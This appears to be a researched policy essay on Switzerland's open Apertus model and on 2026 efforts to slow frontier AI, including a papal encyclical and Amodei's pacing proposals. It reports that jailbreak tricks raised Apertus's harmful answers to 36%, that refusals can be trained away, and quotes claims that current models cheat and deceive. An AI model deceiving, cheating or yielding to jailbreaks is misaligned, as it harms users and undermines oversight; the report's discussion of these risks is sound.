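Apertus is Latin for "open". Like Llama and Qwen, Apertus has open weights, but its developers also published the training code, the steps for preparing the data, and copies of the model from different stages of training. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

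The Apertus team tried to leave out the work of people who did not want AI trained on it. Website owners can express this wish in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may collect. The team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language sites and the million non-English sites that supplied the most text. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's text from the whole collection, which went back to 2013. Developers who respect these files usually check them only on the day they collect the text. The stricter rule removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data.

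This method still puts the burden of opting out on owners. The team took the lack of an available robots.txt file as consent, and a novelist cannot use robots.txt to block a copy of her book on somebody else's site. To keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word, the team left some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model during training. In the team's tests, this largely prevented such copying, even of passages that the model had been trained on 128 times.

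Training the larger model took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, below the 10²⁵ at which the Sanders bill would start to count a model. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the centre's Alps supercomputer.

Frontier developers spend far more. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $30 billion a year if it spreads them evenly from its listing to their deadlines. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the Apertus training run would have cost $18 million, which Anthropic would spend on those two contracts in a little over five hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic's bill includes serving its customers, while the Apertus figure leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. But even if Apertus cost ten times as much, Anthropic would spend that amount in just over two days.

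### How well it performs

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5. They trained the existing models further instead of starting again, added the ability to interpret images and sound and an optional reasoning mode, and quadrupled the maximum input length. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger model with its predecessor and with open-weight models from private companies. The scores below are percentages, measured with the reasoning mode off.

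| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B) | Google's Gemma 4 (31B) | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
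| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

The first Apertus scored lower on every one of these tests than Meta's Llama 3.3, which had been released nine months earlier. Version 1.5 has closed much of that gap, especially in following instructions and mathematics. But the newer Google and Alibaba models still beat it on every test, even on questions about Switzerland, with fewer than half as many parameters. The science test offers four answers to each question, so a score of 32% is only slightly better than guessing. The small version, however, followed instructions better than any other model of its size in the comparison, including Alibaba's.

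Openness alone cannot explain the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data and that performance suffers. But the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and OLMo 3.1 scored 79% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 22% for the larger Apertus, with both models in reasoning mode.

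Comparisons with closed models are harder to find. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has no score for the 2025 version of Apertus because it found no public connection for testing it. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* That is several times the usual lag of the best open-weight models.

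### Who uses it

Swissinfo reported that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and at least 100 adapted versions. These counts are probably better measures of use, since a download may be no more than a quick trial.

The canton of Ticino is moving the automatic translation of its official documents to a version of the small Apertus model that Artificialy adapted. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and can now translate them without sending them to a commercial provider. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS (2026). EPFL researchers have built medical models on Apertus.

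Others have held back, including the Zurich agency Liip, which has not yet used Apertus for a client. Liip tested the model in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, and found version 1.5 more helpful and more willing to admit when it lacked information. But Apertus still lagged behind commercial models on what Liip cares about most, which is whether the sources support every part of an answer.

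Google and Alibaba already give away better models, so Switzerland could arguably have saved its money. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, replies that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" but about AI that organisations can inspect and trust. AI Singapore chose it because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what a model learned from. Switzerland also gains experienced engineers and a model whose next version does not depend on a foreign company's willingness to release it. These are good reasons for a public research programme, but they are less persuasive to a resident who just wants the best answer to a question.

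### The public option

The Public AI Network sees projects like this as the beginning of a "public option", a service that a public body runs alongside private ones. The state would invest in computing centres and datasets that universities and small firms could use to build their own models, and in a public utility that would offer finished models to everybody. The Network believes that regulation can slow AI down, but that a society can direct AI's development only by building it.

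Nathan Sanders and Schneier hope that public models will also put pressure on private companies. Public models can do this only for tasks they do well. Apertus may hold down the price of translating Swiss documents, but a company that needs AI to write code is unlikely to consider it. For such work, open models from private developers probably do much more to restrain prices.

The Network also wants the public to have the final say, for instance through citizens' assemblies or cooperatives that control data. It cites the BBC, whose charter gives it a public purpose instead of a duty to make a profit. Apertus partly meets this aim. Its team publishes the charter of values that guides the model's behaviour, and users can report faults or change their own copies, but none of this gives them a vote on what the laboratory trains next.

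Several other countries have built or adapted models with public support:

- In Spain, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra, which covers Spain's languages and many other European ones.
- In Italy, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome trained Minerva mainly on Italian and English text.
- Germany's government helped to pay for Teuken, which works in all 24 official languages of the European Union.
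- EuroLLM covers the same 24 languages and brings together universities and companies from several European countries.
- Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts existing open models, including Apertus, to the languages of Southeast Asia.

### An open licence and a public benefit

The United Nations uses the term "digital public goods" for open software, data and other digital resources that help countries meet the UN's development goals. The term is narrower than the economist's "public good" because a resource must also have safeguards, such as privacy protection and a commitment to do no harm. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies resources that meet its standard.

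*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study of July 2026, examined what an AI system would need to qualify as a digital public good. The researchers reviewed earlier work, conducted interviews, surveyed 37 people from different sectors and held a workshop with experts. A survey that small can reveal disagreements but cannot measure opinion across whole regions. The study also found, without relying on the survey, that the Alliance had not formally recognised any AI system, even though the Global Digital Compact counts open AI models as digital public goods.

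Part of the difficulty is that source code is the main part of an ordinary program, whereas an AI system also depends on its weights and training data. In his foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, also distinguishes "open", which describes a system's licence, from "public good", which describes who benefits from it.

Anyone may use Apertus commercially under its Apache 2.0 licence, whereas companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence for Llama. But the larger Apertus model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at normal precision, far more than an ordinary computer has. The smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop graphics card has, and the team has released 16 even smaller models. People with cheap equipment can therefore run only the weaker versions of Apertus.

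The study recommends grading openness by degree, since developers may release only some parts of a system. It also calls for evidence of public value and risk, a clear statement of who is responsible for what, and a way for people to seek redress. Funding and renewal would depend on regular reports on results. These rules would direct public money towards models that help people, though a small public laboratory might struggle with the paperwork.

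### Who pays for the answers

Running a model costs money even after it has been trained. Public AI, an online service, lets anyone in Switzerland or abroad chat with Apertus for free. According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland*, the service set aside over 115,000 GPU-hours for the launch month, equivalent to about 160 chips running day and night. Amazon led the list of partners that supplied them, alongside public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia, so even this public service relied partly on a large private company's machines.

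Public AI compares that amount to what a city the size of Geneva, with about 200,000 people, uses for consumer computing in a month. At that rate, serving all nine million people in Switzerland would take roughly 5 million GPU-hours a month, nearly as much as the main training run. This would occupy about 7,000 chips, or two thirds of the Alps supercomputer, which scientists also need for other research. The project's community lead acknowledges that the share Apertus already uses has caused some debate.

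Supporters can reply that the public pays for libraries and roads in the same way, and that a utility could charge users what the service costs. Downloading the model also spreads the expense, because Ticino and Bajour pay for their own machines, but this only helps organisations that can afford hardware. Someone has to fund the service for everyone else each year, and a government looking for savings can cut a chatbot's budget more easily than it can close a road.

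### When a released model proves dangerous

If Apertus turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the Swiss team could withdraw it from its own pages but could not delete the copies on other people's computers, whereas a company can switch off a closed model. Nor could the team remove from those copies any personal data or author's text that had slipped through the filters. The Asian Development Bank, which financed the UN University study, warns in its foreword that full openness could lead to misuse and defeat the purpose of a public good.

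Before the first release, the team tested whether Apertus would help with weapons, medical disinformation or propaganda, and found nothing that justified a delay. But the safeguards were easy to get around. In one standard test, the larger model gave harmful answers to about 10% of direct requests, and to 36% when testers used tricks people had devised to defeat safeguards. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals altogether. To download version 1.5, people must accept rules on acceptable use. This lets the team contact them about updates, but it won't stop someone who intends to break the rules.

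The best defence of the release is that it gave criminals almost nothing they didn't already have. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, the base version of Qwen3.5 answered 70% of questions correctly, and the base version of Apertus 1.5 answered 56%. Anyone looking for such help would choose Qwen3.5, which is also free. Openness also benefits safety because independent researchers can examine the training data and look for faults that a company might miss or conceal.

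This defence holds only while Apertus is less capable than the leading models. If a public laboratory built the most capable model, releasing the weights would give everyone abilities that nobody had before, and the release could not be undone, whatever was discovered later. The laboratory could instead keep the model on its own servers and offer supervised access, as private companies do. The public could still own and use it, but outsiders could no longer inspect or adapt it freely.

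### The contest at the frontier

Apertus gives people access to AI on terms that no company can change, and lets them build on it. It gives them no control over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and no income from those companies. It also does not stop anyone from training a more dangerous system. Under the 2013 race model, Apertus is too far behind to threaten the leader, so it does not change the leading teams' safety levels.

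A much better public model might help indirectly. If a government knew that its citizens would have nearly the best AI no matter who finished first, it would have less to fear from losing, and lower enmity leads the front-runner to take fewer risks. A model two years behind does little to reduce that fear. One only a few months behind would do more, but the laboratory building it would then be close enough to the front to feel pressure to race.

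Open research can even make the leading AI companies slightly faster. In experiments on a smaller model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their changes to the design and training method let it reach the same result with 30% to 40% less training text. They published the details, so companies with thousands of times as much money to spend on chips can use them too.

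## Changing attitudes: the papal encyclical and the calls to slow the race

A public laboratory like the Swiss one requires little more than a budget, but a law that takes half a company's stock, or a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence, also requires many people to change their minds about what owners owe to others and whether winning the race is worth the risk. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter setting out Catholic teaching, made the fullest case so far for a different view of ownership. That summer, employees and heads of AI companies began to argue publicly for a slower race.

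### Property that carries a duty

Leo starts from the common good, which the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s defined as the social conditions that help people and groups reach fulfilment. He adds that it is more than the sum of everyone's private benefits, because people can only create and protect it together.

This leads to the principle of the "universal destination of goods", which holds that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family and that everyone has a right to use them. Private property is still legitimate. Leo describes it as a way to protect and manage goods so that they serve everyone better, but the right to it is never absolute. The owner of a granary, for example, may lock the door against thieves but would violate the principle by letting the grain rot during a famine.

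Earlier popes had worked out how far this duty might go. In *Populorum Progressio* (1967), Paul VI wrote that the common good sometimes requires expropriating large estates that lie unused or cause hardship. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II warned that turning factories into state property does not by itself make them serve society, because a small group of officials may control them. Catholic teaching therefore allows a state to take property in some cases, but expects the new owner to use it for society's benefit.

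### Patents, algorithms and data

Leo extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He argues that when a few people hold these without adequately sharing them or giving others access, a new imbalance arises between those who can take part in the digital economy and those who cannot.

Leo is most specific about data. He writes that because many people contribute to it, its ownership "cannot be left solely in private hands", and he wants societies to find ways to manage it as a shared good. He wants individuals to decide who uses their health data and for whose benefit. Bernie Sanders also starts from the fact that everyone contributed, but concludes that the public should own shares, whereas Leo asks for regulation, participation and universal access to the technology and to the education people need to use it.

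Another Catholic principle, subsidiarity, holds that higher authorities should not take over what families, communities and associations can do themselves. People often cite it against the state, but Leo points out that in the digital world the highest authority is usually a company, which sets the terms of access and keeps the expertise. He wants independent checks on such companies, openness about their algorithms, fair access to data and a way for people to challenge decisions. Subsidiarity is also an argument against a permanent state monopoly, so the encyclical seems to fit a public utility or local data cooperatives better than full nationalisation.

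In his passages on property and business, Leo calls enterprise a potential vocation that can create wealth and improve lives, and says the state has a duty to support business in ways that create jobs. He also wants taxes to fall more heavily on the rich. He does not call in these passages for abolishing private AI companies or for taking a public stake in them. Under this teaching, OpenAI and Anthropic could remain private, but they could not use their models however they liked.

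Leo wants to "disarm" AI, which means freeing it from a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance. He rejects the idea that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He thinks prudence sometimes requires adopting AI more slowly, and that politics must be able to slow things down. He also thinks a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. This is a serious challenge to Anthropic, which writes the document describing the values it trains Claude to follow.

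### How people have read the encyclical

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, calls the extension to digital goods one of the encyclical's most intellectually striking ideas. He reaches a similar diagnosis through human rights and accountability rather than Catholic doctrine, which suggests that people can accept much of the argument without sharing Leo's faith. Tech Policy Press's *Can the Pope’s Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?* argues that the encyclical could become a rallying point for people who already want to control the technology.

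Other readers have found support in the encyclical for quite different policies. Consumer Choice Center's *Pope Leo, open source tech champion?* treats the passage on algorithms and patents as an argument for open-source software. Wolters Kluwer's *Magnifica Humanitas* connects the passage on data to digital service taxes, which countries charge on the revenue that large technology companies earn from their users. Neither policy would accomplish what the other does, so the encyclical leaves governments with most of their choices still to make.

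Leo also does not say whether access or safety should take priority when a developer cannot offer both, a conflict the Apertus team faced when it released its model. He asks for AI that is both accessible and prudently controlled.

### Promises that cost nothing to sign

AI developers accepted a version of the common good principle nine years before the encyclical. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles. The last, headed "Common Good", is almost identical to Bostrom's 2014 principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, but adds "rather than one state or organization". Another principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

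Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI all signed the principles. These included no test of whether a project benefits humanity, no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations, so each signatory could continue building AI and believe that he was keeping his word.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, of 28 July 2026, was more practical. Of its 1,134 initial signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The number soon passed 1,300, and Willison notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

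The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). These tools were for use if slowing down ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). None of the signatories promised to slow down or to stop work on a dangerous model.

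In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to act sooner and work together to remove the risk that their haste would cause a catastrophe.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei went further than the employees and argued that developers should slow down now. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and attack computers, so he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

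Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

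The replies were friendly, but they committed the other companies to little:

- Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised the same access for evaluators. Amodei thought companies might need an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to agree on how fast they develop products. Altman wrote that they need not wait for one, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.
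- Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. This would not slow down a company that uses its best AI internally to build the next one.
- Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, and said a handful of entities must not control it.
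- Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its head, called for a slower one. A company in the lead does have more to gain from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. But companies that are behind also have an obvious motive to call for a slowdown, so this objection would rule out nearly every company that might propose one.

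The governments whose help Amodei needed were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. The second step needs Washington's help and the third needs both governments, so these refusals left the companies able to do little more than each could do alone.

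### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Authorities could block training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

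Without waiting for the law, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to that work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

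Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one it recommends. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). A fixed wait has little effect while each generation takes months to build, but it would slow progress a great deal if AI could build its successor almost instantly. A 14-day wait would then allow 26 generations a year, whereas 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. The law would need to define a "much more capable" model carefully, since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

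Critics thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Bernie Sanders is sponsoring the bill to ban superintelligence, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* also reports that safety experts thought the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

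The disagreement is partly about what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz believes that even the best practices in the industry are inadequate. If so, getting everyone to copy them doesn't justify the extra speed.

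### What Americans tell pollsters

Public opinion is more cautious than Trump's position, but poll answers depend on the question. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed, and to say how much an American lead mattered. That autumn the Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI. In a 2024 poll that TIME reported, the AI Policy Institute, which also favours stricter controls, had asked about being first.

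| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same people | Is it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% "not until it is proven safe" or "never"; 5% for fast development without regulation |
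| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | About 1,000 people | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI? | 75% of Democrats and of Republicans for care |

Gallup found that most Americans want the country to lead in AI and also want safety rules that might slow development, so a politician can quote the first result to defend the race and the second to restrain it. The AI Policy Institute's question makes caution especially attractive by presenting it as a defence against terrorists and foreign enemies. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban.

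In the poll that Pearl reported in 2026, more than two thirds of Americans supported a stock plan like Sanders's. Support for sharing the gains may depend on who appears to pay. In a 2017 Gallup survey, 48% supported a basic income for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Of those supporters, 80% wanted the companies that profit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% would pay higher taxes themselves. A public stake sounds free to most voters, so support might fall if the poll question mentioned lower pension savings or directors chosen by a president the respondent dislikes.

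### Can a norm hold when breaking it pays?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. If so, a statement of shared values will not help unless it makes racing less advantageous. In a trust dilemma, where each company would prefer to slow down if the others did too, such a statement can help by changing what each expects the others to do.

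In a made-up example, a company's payoff is 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If employees and customers punish racing enough to lower the company's payoff from racing by 0.5, a one-half chance is enough. Outside evaluators can make the company more confident in its rival because they can report whether the rival is holding back.

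Past calls to pause research have had mixed results. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments combining genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference in 1975, also at Asilomar, agreed on safety rules under which the work could resume. But most of these researchers worked for universities, relied on public grants and lost little by waiting. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised a letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, which became one of the competitors.

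The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging, though still limited. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and Anthropic accepted a six-week delay even though the typical lead at the frontier has lasted about seven weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so investors did not obviously punish the company, but one day's trading proves little. The report also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September. Anthropic had released two earlier that month.

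American companies would also lose more of their lead the longer they held back. If they all waited six weeks and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the wait would use up about a fifth of the average American lead of seven months. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain would use up all of it.
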